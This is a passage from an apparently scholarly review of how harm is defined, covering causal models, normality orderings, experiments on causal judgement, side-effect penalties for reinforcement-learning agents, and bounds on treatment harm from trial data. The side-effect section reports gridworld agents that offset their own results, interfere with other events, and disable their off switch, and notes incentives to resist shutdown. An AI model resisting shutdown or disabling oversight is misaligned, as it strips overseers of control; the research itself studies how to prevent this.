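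Adding up harm across people raises further problems. Suppose a hospital could kidnap Billy, a healthy passer-by, and use his organs to save five patients who would otherwise die. Killing him would produce the higher total utility. Beckers and colleagues answer that if the default for everyone is to continue in their current state of health, taking Billy's organs harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody. This answer works only if each patient's default is the death she is heading for. If her default is being alive and ill, as she is now, her death is below the default and a transplant would have prevented it, so leaving Billy alone would harm five people.

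Alastair Norcross described a puzzle in which three judgements about harm form a circle. Most people think that one premature death is a greater harm than any number of moderate headaches, including 5 million. Those 5 million headaches seem a greater harm than exposing 5 million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death, since people accept such a risk when they drive out to buy painkillers. Yet exposing 5 million people to that risk seems worse than one death, since about five of them will die.

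Beckers and colleagues break the circle by pointing out that the two judgements about risk come from different stories. One story is about driving, a familiar risk that people treat as zero. The other is about poisonous gas in a city, an unfamiliar risk that people weigh too heavily. This difference explains why people make all three judgements, but it doesn't show that the judgements are correct, because about five people die in either story.

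It also leaves the first judgement unexplained, because if each headache does any harm at all, enough of them will add up to more than a death. They therefore propose a penalty for unfairness. The modeller lists in advance the groups that a policy must not single out, such as ethnic groups, neighbourhoods or even individuals. If the average harm in one of these groups exceeds the population average by more than a set amount, the model adds a fixed penalty to the total. One person's death incurs the penalty, but headaches spread over everyone do not. A large enough penalty gives the intuitive answer for a given population, but any fixed penalty is finite, so enough headaches will still outweigh the death.

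### The cost of computing it

Even for one person, deciding whether an act caused harm can require checking every set of facts that could be held fixed. With 20 variables, there are more than a million sets. Beckers and colleagues prove that this yes-or-no question is *DP-complete*, so it is at least as hard as the problems in the class NP, many of which have no known fast general method. Calculating the amount of harm is also intractable in general, and the time needed probably grows exponentially with the number of variables.

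They expect most practical models to be small enough for an exhaustive search. Richens and colleagues doubt this and cite their own aripiprazole model, in which the dose can take any value in a range, so nobody can list all the alternatives. That model is easier to handle than it sounds, because it has no variables between the dose and the outcome to hold fixed, and a computer could search for the best dose numerically. A clinical model with many intermediate variables would be much harder. Using only the but-for test, which holds nothing fixed, would make the calculation fast, but Batman's heart attack would again count as harmless to him.

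## Normality as a hidden baseline: the unwatered plants

A couple go away for a hot, dry week. Their gardener has promised to water the plants but doesn't, and the plants die. They would have lived if the gardener had watered them, or if Queen Elizabeth II had. Both omissions pass the but-for test, yet the couple will blame only the gardener.

The equations of a causal model treat the two omissions alike. Let H be 1 if the weather is hot, G be 1 if the gardener waters the plants, Q be 1 if the Queen does, and D be 1 if the plants die. Then:

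D := H × (1 − G) × (1 − Q)

Swapping G and Q leaves the equation unchanged, and both variables are actually 0. A definition of causation that uses only the equations and the facts must therefore count both omissions as causes or neither. *Cause by Omission and Norm* (Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard, 2016) gives the example of a friend, Mary, who agreed to water a plant, and George Bush, who had nothing to do with it. The paper notes that if one such omission is a cause, far too many others are too. The obvious difference is that Mary promised to water the plant, but her promise doesn't change how water affects it.

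### Ranking the alternatives

*Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) adds a *normality ordering* to the causal model, which ranks possible situations from more to less normal. The model's equations still determine what would have happened, and the ranking determines which alternatives count.

They start from Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause. They use the term *witness* for the alternative situation in which the act is different and the outcome doesn't occur, and they require the witness to be at least as normal as what actually happened. The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, who observed that when people imagine how an event might not have happened, they change what was exceptional about it and keep what was routine.

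The witness for the gardener's omission is a hot week in which he waters the plants and the Queen doesn't. Because he promised to water them, this is at least as normal as what happened, so his omission is a cause. The witness for the Queen's omission is a hot week in which she waters the plants and the gardener doesn't. This is less normal than what happened, so her omission is not a cause. The hot weather is also a cause if a cool week would have been at least as normal as a hot one.

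Halpern and Hitchcock also grade causes by how normal their best witness is, which helps explain why people often name only one cause. When somebody starts a fire by striking a match, people name the match because a situation without it is normal, while one without oxygen is not. If the fire started in a laboratory chamber that technicians normally keep free of oxygen, people might name the oxygen as well.

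Philosophers disagree about whether omissions are causes at all, and the ordering can represent each position. The table uses a simpler story, in which the weather is hot and one neighbour doesn't water the flowers.

| Position | Defenders | How normal is it that the neighbour waters? | Is her omission a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions are never causes | Beebee, Moore | Less normal than not watering | No |
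| Omissions have a secondary status | Dowe, Hall | At least as normal as not watering, but less normal than cool weather | Yes, but less so than the weather |
| Omissions are genuine causes | Lewis, Schaffer | About as normal as cool weather | Yes, about as much as the weather |
| It depends on what she was supposed to do | McGrath | Normal only if somebody could expect it of her | Only if somebody could expect it of her |

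Only the last position distinguishes the gardener from the Queen. The third implies that all the neighbours are causes too, although nobody asked them to water the plants. The first requires a distinction between omissions and actions, which is sometimes hard to draw. For example, if someone survives a gas attack by holding her breath, it is unclear whether she did something or merely omitted to breathe.

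The ordering need not rank every pair of situations. Suppose an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a man's coffee, and a bodyguard adds an antidote. The man lives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote. The equation has the same form when lightning and a dropped match start a forest fire that either could have started alone. People accept that the lightning and the match both caused the fire, but most would deny that the antidote saved the man. The witness for the antidote is a situation with poison and no antidote. It is less normal than what happened because it includes the poison, and more normal because it lacks the antidote, so Halpern and Hitchcock leave the two situations unranked, and the antidote fails the test.

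They acknowledge that a more detailed model could give the same result without any ranking, by adding a variable for whether the antidote neutralised any poison. That doesn't work for the plants, because water from the Queen would have worked as well as water from the gardener, however much detail we add about soil and roots.

### When duty and habit conflict

"Normal" can mean several things. A *statistical* norm is what usually happens. *Prescriptive* norms, which include moral rules, laws and institutional policies, concern what ought to happen. Norms of *proper functioning* concern how something, such as a heart or a car engine, is supposed to work. Halpern and Hitchcock allow all of these to influence the ordering, because people move easily from one to another. They admit that moving between them this way can do damage. Less than a hundred years ago, schools often forced left-handed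 pupils to write with their right hands, as if everyone should do what most people do.

The philosopher Jonathan Livengood asked Halpern and Hitchcock about a neighbour who has agreed to water the flowers but is known to be unreliable. Watering is normal given her promise but abnormal given her record, which raises the question of whether people could escape responsibility by cultivating a reputation for negligence. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that she would be just as culpable, but that people would call her less of a cause and put some of the responsibility on the homeowner who chose her. They leave the question to experiments and further argument.

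Their own rule gives a stranger answer if nobody decides whether her promise or her record of negligence counts for more in judging what is normal. The situation in which she waters the flowers then can't be compared in normality with what happened, so it can't serve as a witness. Under the rule, her omission is therefore not a cause at all, and her reputation for negligence excuses her completely.

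### Pens, coins and a machine without oil

*Causal judgment and moral judgment* (Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, 2008) reports the best-known experiment on norms and causes. In its scenario, a receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice both groups take pens. Professor Smith and an assistant each take one, and later the receptionist has no pen when she needs to write down an important message.

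Each participant rated one of two statements, that Professor Smith caused the problem or that the assistant did, from −3 (completely disagree) to +3 (completely agree). The average rating was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant. The two acts have the same place in the causal structure, since the receptionist would have had a pen if either person hadn't taken one. Professors also typically take pens, so the statistical norm doesn't explain the gap.

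The gap was smaller when Justin Sytsma, Livengood and David Rose repeated the experiment. On their scale from 1 to 7, the professor averaged 4.05, close to the neutral score of 4, and the assistant averaged 2.51. That difference of 1.54 points is less than half of the original 3.4. In a version where professors were also allowed to take pens, the professor's score fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, although the rules for assistants hadn't changed. Halpern and Hitchcock take this kind of shift as evidence that people judge causes partly by comparing them.

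When statistical and prescriptive norms conflict, the prescriptive ones seem to matter more. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes a version of the pen case by Craig Roxborough and Jill Cumby in which assistants are allowed to take pens but never do, and professors always take them even though they aren't allowed to. Participants still tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant didn't.

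Unusual events have a similar effect even when nobody breaks a rule. In another experiment that Icard and colleagues describe, Alex wins a game if a coin lands heads and two dice total more than a stated number. He gets heads and rolls a 12. People were less inclined to say he won because of the coin when he needed more than 11, which is unlikely, than when he needed more than 2. The difference disappears if either the coin or the dice would have been enough to win.

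Icard and colleagues explain these results by supposing that people sample alternatives, and imagine normal ones more often than abnormal ones. Let c be the share of samples in which the event they are judging occurs, and a the share in which the other event does. When they imagine the first event absent, they check whether the outcome would have failed to occur. When they imagine it present, they check whether it would have been enough for the outcome, given that the other event may or may not occur. If the outcome needs both events, the strength of the first as a cause is:

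(1 − c) × 1 + c × a = 1 − c(1 − a)

Suppose people imagine the assistant taking a pen in 80% of samples and the professor in 20%. The professor's strength is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96, and the assistant's is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. If professors are also allowed to take pens and the professor's percentage rises to 80%, both strengths become 0.84, so the professor's falls and the assistant's rises, as in the replication.

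If either event would have been enough, removing one makes no difference, and the strength is c. An *abnormal* event should then seem less of a cause than a normal one. Icard and colleagues confirmed this prediction in two experiments. Halpern and Hitchcock's ordering gives no reason to expect this weaker judgement, because their witness in such a case is a situation in which neither event occurs, and the more abnormal the event was, the more normal its absence is. *Following the FAD* reports another mismatch between their theory and ordinary judgements, in variations on a simple scenario from the literature.

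Henne and colleagues tested omissions. In an invented game called Bash Ball, Zach doesn't tell his teammate Harmon where an opponent is, and the opponent knocks Harmon out of the game. When the rules allowed Zach to speak, 21 of 29 participants (72%) agreed that his silence caused Harmon to go out. When the rules forbade it, 7 of 29 (24%) agreed. But a rule against speaking may also have made people think Zach had no real alternative.

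Their second experiment avoids this difficulty. A machine breaks down because neither Janet, whose job is to oil it, nor her coworker Kate has done so. When Kate was the backup, 92% of participants said her omission caused the breakdown, but only 21% did when nobody expected her to oil the machine. About 95% said Janet's omission caused it in both versions. The coin and dice results suggest that Janet should have seemed less of a cause when Kate was the backup, but that change might not show up in yes-or-no answers when nearly everyone says yes.

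If Mike knocks over a bottle and Peter stops Jack from catching it, most people think Mike caused the spill more than Peter did. According to *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention*, people's judgements in such cases also depend on norms.

Researchers still disagree about what the participants mean. Some participants may say that Professor Smith caused the problem because they want to blame him. Others may understand "caused the problem" as "is responsible for the problem". Such answers would be poor evidence for a definition of harm, because harm is supposed to be distinct from wrongdoing. The sampling explanation fits the whole pattern better than a simple wish to blame does, particularly the results with coins and dice, where there is nobody to blame. But it doesn't rule out that *moral* norms affect people's answers in one of these two ways.

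### Tips, caddies and clubs already paid for

In definitions of harm, norms can also determine the default utility, the level of well-being against which harm is measured. Suppose Batman eats in a restaurant and keeps the money he might have left as a tip. Beckers and colleagues say that he harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and almost always get them, but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip. The act, the causal structure and the waiter's utilities can be exactly the same in both places, with only the default utility differing.

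They treat the golf clubs in the same way. Suppose Batman is a professional golfer who has bought Robin, his caddy of many years, a new set at the start of every season. Then it is plausible that Robin's default is to have new clubs, and that Batman harms him by keeping them. A definition with a default action can make the same adjustment, as it did for the shop assistant who withholds clubs that a customer has paid for.

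The norms behind these verdicts differ in strength. The customer has a contract. The American waiter can appeal to a custom, and his income depends on it. Robin, the caddy, has only a history of receiving gifts, and someone who thinks people can lose only what they were entitled to will say that he is disappointed but unharmed.

A default utility also doesn't solve the problem of the plants, because it applies to the couple and not to the people who might have helped them. If the couple's default is to come home to living plants, the outcome is below it, and the Queen's omission is a but-for cause of that outcome. By the definition of Beckers and colleagues, she then harmed the couple just as the gardener did. If the default is low enough that the outcome isn't below it, neither of them harmed the couple. One could leave the Queen out of the model, but then an unstated judgement about whom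 to include takes the place of a normality ordering. A default action handles the case more easily because it can differ from person to person. The gardener's is to water the plants, and the Queen's is to stay at home.

### Does harm presuppose morality?

Mill's principle uses harm to determine what people may do. Suppose two Americans disagree about whether diners owe waiters a tip. They can't settle this by asking whether leaving nothing harms the waiter, because the answer depends on a default, which itself depends on what diners owe. If judgments of harm always depend on what people owe each other, we can't use them to work out what we owe.

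Halpern and Hitchcock notice that we can't tell who broke a norm such as "don't cause problems" until we have identified the cause. We can tell that Professor Smith broke the department's policy on pens without knowing what he caused, because the policy existed before anybody asked who caused the shortage. "Do no harm" has the same defect as "don't cause problems" if it is meant to set the baseline for harm. Promises, contracts and customs don't, since they can bind people whether or not harm follows, as the gardener's promise did.

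So the definition need not be circular, but it makes harm depend on norms that somebody must accept first. Halpern and Hitchcock accept this dependence for causation. They regard the equations as objective, but think judgements of actual causation assign responsibility after the event and so shouldn't be expected to be free of values. Hitchcock and Knobe add that such judgements are useful because they help us identify what we should change. For example, it is easier to remind the gardener to water the plants than to get the Queen to do it. But the couple's loss is the same whoever could most easily have prevented it, so this argument better supports using norms to choose among causes than to decide whether anyone is worse off.

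An unjust norm can hide harm. Suppose diners in a town tip every waiter except those from one ethnic minority. If the default for each waiter is how diners usually treat waiters of his ethnicity, a diner who doesn't tip a minority waiter does him no harm, but would harm any other waiter by not tipping. A default based on fairness gives a better answer, but only if the person applying it already recognises that the custom is unfair.

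Norms also change over time. After Batman's first gift, Robin had no reason to expect another, but after ten he did. Each gift therefore adds to the harm Batman can do by stopping. If Batman stops and several seasons pass without new clubs, Robin's default may fall again until Batman does no harm by keeping the clubs. Beckers and colleagues give no rule for how many seasons this takes.

The same moral view can affect a verdict twice. Fiery Cushman, Knobe and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong found that people with opposing views on abortion and euthanasia also disagreed, in line with those views, about what the person who performed the act had caused. According to Beckers and colleagues, people disagree about whether a doctor harms a suffering patient by euthanasia because they choose different defaults. Someone who disapproves of euthanasia may therefore both choose a higher default and be more inclined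 to call the doctor the cause.

### Stating the default

Beckers and colleagues see the freedom to choose a default as an advantage of their definition, because it shows what people disagree about. Their example is a hospital that uses an automated system to look for tumours in brain scans. The system is more accurate overall than doctors, but it misses one patient's operable tumour, and he dies without surgery. His family and the hospital agree that he would probably have lived if a doctor had read the scan. The family compares his death with that outcome. The hospital says that using the system is the best policy, and that the only fair comparison is with outcomes that were possible under it.

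Without stated defaults, the family would claim harm, the hospital would deny it, and they might seem to disagree about medicine. Once both state their defaults, a court can ask whether the patient was entitled to a human reading. Halpern and Hitchcock similarly argue that, in disputes about causes, a lawyer who relies on a particular view of what is normal has to argue for it, and opponents can challenge the argument.

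For that to work, the parties must state the norm as well as the number, because a default utility of 1 for survival could rest on what usually happens, what the hospital promised or what patients deserve. If most hospitals adopt such systems, human readings will become unusual. A default based on frequency will then shift in the hospital's favor, even if nobody has answered the family's argument, while one based on what the hospital promised this patient will stay the same.

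## Baselines for side effects: the vase on the conveyor belt

A designer trains a robot to carry boxes by giving it points for every delivery. If a vase stands on the shortest route, the robot may learn to walk straight through it, because the designer didn't think to deduct points for broken vases. This kind of training is called *reinforcement learning*, and the broken vase is a *side effect*. Nobody can list every side effect in advance, so some researchers penalise the learning program, or *agent*, for changing the world more than its task requires. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggests this should help because people's surroundings already suit them fairly well, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. To measure the change, the designer must decide what to compare the changed world with.

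Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this total reward:

r − β × d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the current state of the world, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far s is from s′, and β sets the size of the penalty. An agent making an omelette will still break eggs, because the reward outweighs the penalty, but it will not break a vase to save two seconds, because the penalty outweighs the time saved.

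### Lifting the vase

Their main example is a *gridworld*, a small simulated world in which the agent moves from square to square. A conveyor belt carries a vase towards its end, where the vase will fall and break. The agent gets a reward for taking the vase off the belt, and the designer wants it to do that and then leave the vase alone. There are three obvious baselines:

- the *starting state*, which is the world as it was when the agent began;
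- *inaction*, which is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted;
- *stepwise inaction*, which is the world as it would be if the agent had acted as it did until now but had done nothing at this one step.

Both inaction baselines use doing nothing as the default action. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues adopted it in a revised version of their paper.

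Suppose the agent has five steps and can lift the vase on the first. After each step, it loses 1 point if the vase will end up broken in one of the two situations and whole in the other, assuming the agent does nothing more. A vase on the belt will end up broken. The starting state is a snapshot, so the vase counts as whole in it.

| Baseline | Never touches the vase | Lifts it and leaves it | Lifts it, then puts it back on step 2 |
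|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Inaction | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Stepwise inaction | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose the agent earns 10 points, once only, for lifting the vase off the belt. In the inaction baseline the vase breaks, and the agent loses points for as long as the actual state differs from that baseline. Leaving the vase in safety therefore scores only 5, so the agent does best by lifting the vase, collecting the points and putting it back to be smashed, which scores 9. Researchers call undoing the effect in this way *offsetting*. With stepwise inaction, the agent loses 1 point for lifting the vase. After that, doing nothing keeps the vase safe, so leaving it there brings no further penalty and scores 9, while putting it back loses another point and scores 8.

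Immerman's rule has the same structure in the case where Batman gives Robin the golf clubs and then takes them back, because the verdict depends on where the action begins. Immerman was content to leave the starting point open, but a designer has to specify one in the code, and the agent then learns whatever behaviour that choice rewards.

Using the starting state as the baseline gives the right answer for the vase, but it would penalise the agent for letting the vase break even if nobody had asked it to save anything. In a second gridworld, the belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent's only task is to walk to a goal square. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can never return to its starting state, so the agent has a reason to take the food away first. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. The temporal baseline has the same problem when it counts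 a patient's slow decline against her doctor.

### Reachable states and random goals

A full penalty also needs a measure of difference. One could ask how hard it is to get back to the baseline state, but then any irreversible act earns the maximum penalty, and breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability* instead:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max{0, R(s′; x) − R(s; x)}

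The sum runs over every possible state x, and |S| is the number of states. R(s; x) is how easily the agent can get from s to x. If that takes n steps, R is γⁿ, where γ is a number slightly below 1. If the agent can never get there, R is 0. When γ is 1, R ignores delays and measures only whether the agent can reach x.

A room with two vases has four possible states. While both vases are whole, the agent can reach all four. After breaking one vase it can reach two, and after breaking both it can reach one. With γ = 1 and a baseline in which both vases are whole, the penalty is 2/4 for breaking one vase and 3/4 for breaking both.

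Turner and colleagues replaced states with goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of extra reward functions that it never has to pursue, and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could still earn on goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is doing nothing. The agent's reward is its task reward minus λ times the penalty, after dividing the penalty by a scaling factor. The goals can be random because breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, so the agent doesn't need to know its designers' real goal. As few as five random goals were enough to prevent side effects.

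Relative reachability penalises only losses, while this measure also penalises gains. Turner and colleagues wanted to discourage an agent from disabling its own off switch. An agent that does so keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, so a measure that counts only losses gives it no reason to leave the switch alone. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains also makes it harder for the agent to make changes that people want.

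### What the agents learned

The experiments from 2018 to 2020 largely confirmed these predictions. Krakovna and colleagues scored each agent from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the best possible behaviour. With the starting state as baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi and scored 0. With either inaction baseline, they scored close to 1. In the vase task, relative reachability with the inaction baseline and γ = 0.99 scored 0 because the agent put the vase back on the belt. All the penalties did well with the stepwise inaction baseline.

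The zero arises because relative reachability counts a world with a broken vase as one more state the agent should be able to reach. In the baseline the vase is already broken, but an agent that has saved it would need several steps to break it, and is penalized for the delay. With γ = 1 the delay carries no penalty, and the agent leaves the vase safe.

An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 on the vase and 0.8 on the sushi, so these two tests show only which penalties create new problems. A third gridworld, where the agent has to move a box to reach its goal, showed that penalties can help. The unpenalised agent pushed the box into a corner where it could not be retrieved, and scored 0. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1 with every baseline. But the researchers chose β separately for each penalty and gridworld, using a score that reflected what the designer really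 wanted, and a designer who has such a score has little need for a general penalty.

Turner and colleagues tested their agent in five gridworlds and then changed one design choice at a time. The full version passed all five. With the inaction baseline, the agent put the vase back on the belt. With the starting state as the baseline, it stopped a moving pallet unrelated to its task and disabled its off switch. The original form of relative reachability, with an inaction baseline, failed the vase and off-switch tests, though they expected it to pass all five with their baseline and their way of counting gains.

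In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) studied side effects in large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. Preserving the agent's ability to pursue a single random goal was enough to avoid many side effects there.

### The open door

Stepwise inaction can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing at that step, so the baseline also includes a broken vase. The usual remedy, as in the table, is to compare what would follow from acting and from not acting if the agent did nothing afterwards.

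*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows that a stepwise penalty can fail even when it looks ahead. In its example, an agent must open the front door of a house to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The stepwise penalty penalises the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so walking away adds no further penalty. A measure that also penalises gains would even penalise the agent for closing the door, because that saves a vase that would otherwise break.

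Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo something the agent did earlier, so the inaction baseline encourages both and stepwise inaction encourages neither. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the two cases differ in whether the effect was part of the purpose of the task. The agent lifted the vase in order to save it, but the draught was only a by-product of going out. They therefore went back to the inaction baseline and suggested rewarding the agent for every step that the vase is off the belt. In the five-step example, a reward of 2 points a step would give a net 10 − 5 = 5 for leaving the vase in safety and 2 − 1 = 1 for putting it back.

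Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise three objections. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other side effects of the finished state. Second, some tasks have no finished state. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing the task has a reason to resist being switched off. They conclude that the field needs a new baseline.

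The 2020 paper also changed the measure. The agent earns extra reward for being able to complete possible *future tasks*, such as putting flowers in the vase. For each task, the extra reward depends on:

V = E[γ^max(n, n′)]

n is the number of steps the task would take from the current state, n′ is the number it would take from the inaction baseline, and E is the average over chance. The reward depends on the larger of n and n′, so the agent gains nothing by saving the sushi, which nobody could use in the baseline. The agent took the sushi in every episode without a baseline and never took it with one. When a neural network estimated the values, the agent took it 0.64 times per episode without a baseline and 0.05 times with one. In the hardest gridworld, where the agent collects three coins among three boxes, the agent with the extra reward and estimated values caused about one side effect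 per episode, compared with three for the agent with no extra reward.

Krakovna and colleagues proved that, when nothing happens by chance, this version never gives the agent a reason to interfere. But suppose a person walks into the room and, 10% of the time, knocks over a vase. The agent should leave her alone on those occasions and not break the vase on the others. An average over all occasions can't distinguish the two cases. The agent has to know what would have happened *this* time, which is the kind of question Pearl's three-step procedure answers. In a simulator, one can do this by rerunning the same random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues did not see how to do it anywhere else.

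### Doing without a victim

None of these formulas includes a person or her well-being, so the designer can skip two of the five inputs that a definition of harm requires. The formulas are therefore easier to apply, but they measure something other than harm. Relative reachability with γ = 1 does not penalize a robot for stealing Bob's wallet if it could still return it, but does penalize a robot for shredding an old newspaper for him. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that attainable utility preservation and the future-task method protect the agent's own options, whereas the paper's rule concerns harm to those the agent's actions affect.

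They still need a baseline and a model. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect simulator of what happens when the agent does nothing, and Turner and colleagues let theirs plan nine steps ahead with perfect models. Without a model, Turner and colleagues' agent passed four of the five tests but disabled its off switch. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), which tests whether simulated robots can recover from what they do, relies on an oracle in the simulator to determine what they can undo. Learned models may help. In *Look Back* (2026), whose experiments are not about side effects, agents trained with a learned model of how other actions would have turned out did as well as agents trained with the true outcomes.

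Even a perfect model doesn't help if inaction is a bad baseline. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing for a moment, the car crashes. The agent is therefore not penalized for spilling coffee on the seats, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. This is another case of preemption, in which the crash corresponds to the cannonball that would have killed Batman.

Lindner and colleagues conclude that the baseline should be a safe policy, which for driving may have to come from experts. Krakovna and colleagues had said that it should represent whatever happens by default, however bad, because the agent does not cause those outcomes. That is reasonable for a cleaning robot that stands still, but much less convincing for an agent that is already steering a car, because we would blame it for letting go of the wheel.

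The world may also be so sensitive that every action has large effects. If moving across a room alters next month's weather, the outcome of each step differs enormously from the outcome of doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues warn that the agent will then either not act at all or, with a smaller penalty, cause real damage that the penalty does not distinguish from a change in the weather. Describing the world more coarsely helps only in part, since a coarse description still includes the weather.

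### From vases to office records

Some recent work keeps the older measures but changes how they enter the agent's objective. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes an extended form of attainable utility preservation one of five separate objectives and ranks obedience and low impact above the task. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps stepwise inaction but penalises only changes for the worse.

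According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly looked for side effects in agents built on language models, which send messages and edit files, when testing a finished agent. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) also tests finished agents, but its baseline is an explicit list of the changes that the user authorised. It compares every change an agent makes to shared records with this list and calls anything outside it *collateral damage*. If an agent deletes a colleague's appointment and then restores it, the test still counts the deletion, even if the calendar ends up exactly as it was. An agent therefore can't improve its result by offsetting, and the test doesn't require a model of what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. It does require someone to write the list, which is a norm about what the agent may do, like the promises and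 policies that set the default in the cases of the gardener and the pens.

*Can You Undo It?* (2026) also relies on declarations instead of predictions. People record in a registry how reversible each type of action is, and software looks up the entry before the agent acts. The lookup is mechanical, but writing and reviewing the entries still takes judgement.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) uses the person acting alone as the baseline for an agent that gives advice, and points out that we can, in principle, observe this baseline. But unaided skill fades with disuse. If we compare an assisted doctor with what she could do alone today, her loss of skill is already part of the baseline, just as the falling vase was. The paper avoids this by holding her original ability fixed, and leaves the decline to future work.

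## What data can show about harm: one trial, several counts of victims

A researcher with a simulator can rerun the same world without an agent's act and see what changes, but a medical researcher can only treat some patients, leave others untreated and compare the groups. Suppose she assigns thousands of patients at random, and 50% survive untreated while 80% survive with treatment. How many patients does the treatment kill who would have lived without it?

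### Anything from 0 to 20%

Each patient has two *potential outcomes*: what happens to her if she gets the treatment and what happens if she doesn't. Only one of them ever occurs. When the outcomes are life and death, there are four kinds of patient. Let K be the share whom the treatment would kill, S the share it would save, A the share who live either way and D the share who die either way. The trial establishes two facts about them:

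- A + K = 0.5, because these patients survive untreated;
- A + S = 0.8, because these patients survive with treatment.

Subtracting the first from the second gives S − K = 0.3. K and D together make up the 20% who die after treatment, so K is at most 0.2. Every value of K from 0 to 0.2 fits the trial results. The table shows three of these possibilities as counts per 100 patients.

| | K = 0 | K = 0.1 | K = 0.2 |
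|---|---|---|---|
| Killed by the treatment | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Saved by it | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Live either way | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Die either way | 20 | 10 | 0 |

The first two columns are the two treatments with equal survival that Richens and colleagues imagined. A larger trial would give better estimates of the 50% and the 80%, but all three columns have exactly those survival rates, so the range would be just as wide with a million patients. Dawid and Senn (2023) point out in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* that we cannot know the treatment's effect on a particular patient even after seeing her outcome. If she died after treatment, the probability that she would have lived without it is K/0.2, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

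Assumptions can narrow the range. If the treatment never kills anyone who would have lived, K is 0, but that assumes the answer. The independence assumption Richens and colleagues made for their second treatment gives 0.1. Both assumptions concern how one patient's two outcomes are related, so this trial can't test either.

### Sorting patients into groups

Information about the patients can narrow the range without any such assumption. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives the narrowest range that the data allow when researchers also record features such as age or a genetic marker. Let μ₀(X) be the survival rate of untreated patients with features X, and μ₁(X) the rate for treated patients with the same features. Then:

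E[max{0, μ₀(X) − μ₁(X)}] ≤ K ≤ E[min{μ₀(X), 1 − μ₁(X)}]

E is the average over all patients. The formula applies the reasoning of the last section to each group separately and averages the results.

Suppose half of the patients in the trial carry a certain gene. Among carriers, 95% survive untreated and 75% survive with treatment. Among the others, the figures are 5% and 85%. The overall rates are still 50% and 80%. The treatment must kill at least 20% of carriers, because their death rate rises from 5% to 25%, and at most 25%, because no more than that die with it. It kills at most 5% of the others, because only 5% would have lived untreated. Over all patients, K is now between 10% and 15%.

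The lower limit rises above zero only if some identifiable group does worse on average with the treatment. A doctor who knows about the gene would stop treating carriers, and the lower limit would then return to zero. Kallus proves that when each group gets whatever is best for it on average, the data can never establish that anyone got the wrong treatment, although in the example up to 5% might have.

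The range shrinks to a single number only if, in almost every group, everyone has the same outcome with the treatment or everyone has the same outcome without it. Kallus calls such cases degenerate. He also gives a method for estimating the limits from a finite sample. When most of the fitted survival rates are wrong, the method errs towards too wide a range. He tested it in simulations and in a case study of French programmes that help unemployed people find work.

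### People who choose for themselves

Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, propose supplementing the trial with a survey of people who decided for themselves whether to take the drug. Researchers usually distrust such surveys because people who choose a drug differ from those who avoid it, but Mueller and Pearl make use of that difference. Suppose 10% of patients die in each arm of a trial, with or without the drug, but everyone in the survey survives. The drug must then affect whether some people survive, since otherwise their choices could not have kept them all alive.

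The main example is a drug for a deadly disease. In the trial, after rounding, 49% of each sex survive with the drug and 21% without it. In the survey, 70% of each sex choose the drug. Among men in the survey, 70% survive whether or not they take it. Among women, 27% of those who take it survive, compared with 70% of those who don't.

Of every 100 men, 70 choose the drug, and 49 of them survive. The trial shows that if all 100 took it, 49 would survive. The men who choose the drug already make up all 49 of those survivors, so none of the 30 who avoid it would survive on it. Yet 21 of the 30 survive without it, so the drug would kill 21 men in every 100. The same subtraction gives the other entries in the table.

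| Out of 100 men and 100 women | Number | Would survive with the drug | Would survive without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who choose the drug | 70 | 49 | 0 |
| Men who avoid it | 30 | 0 | 21 |
| Women who choose the drug | 70 | 19 | 0 |
| Women who avoid it | 30 | 30 | 21 |

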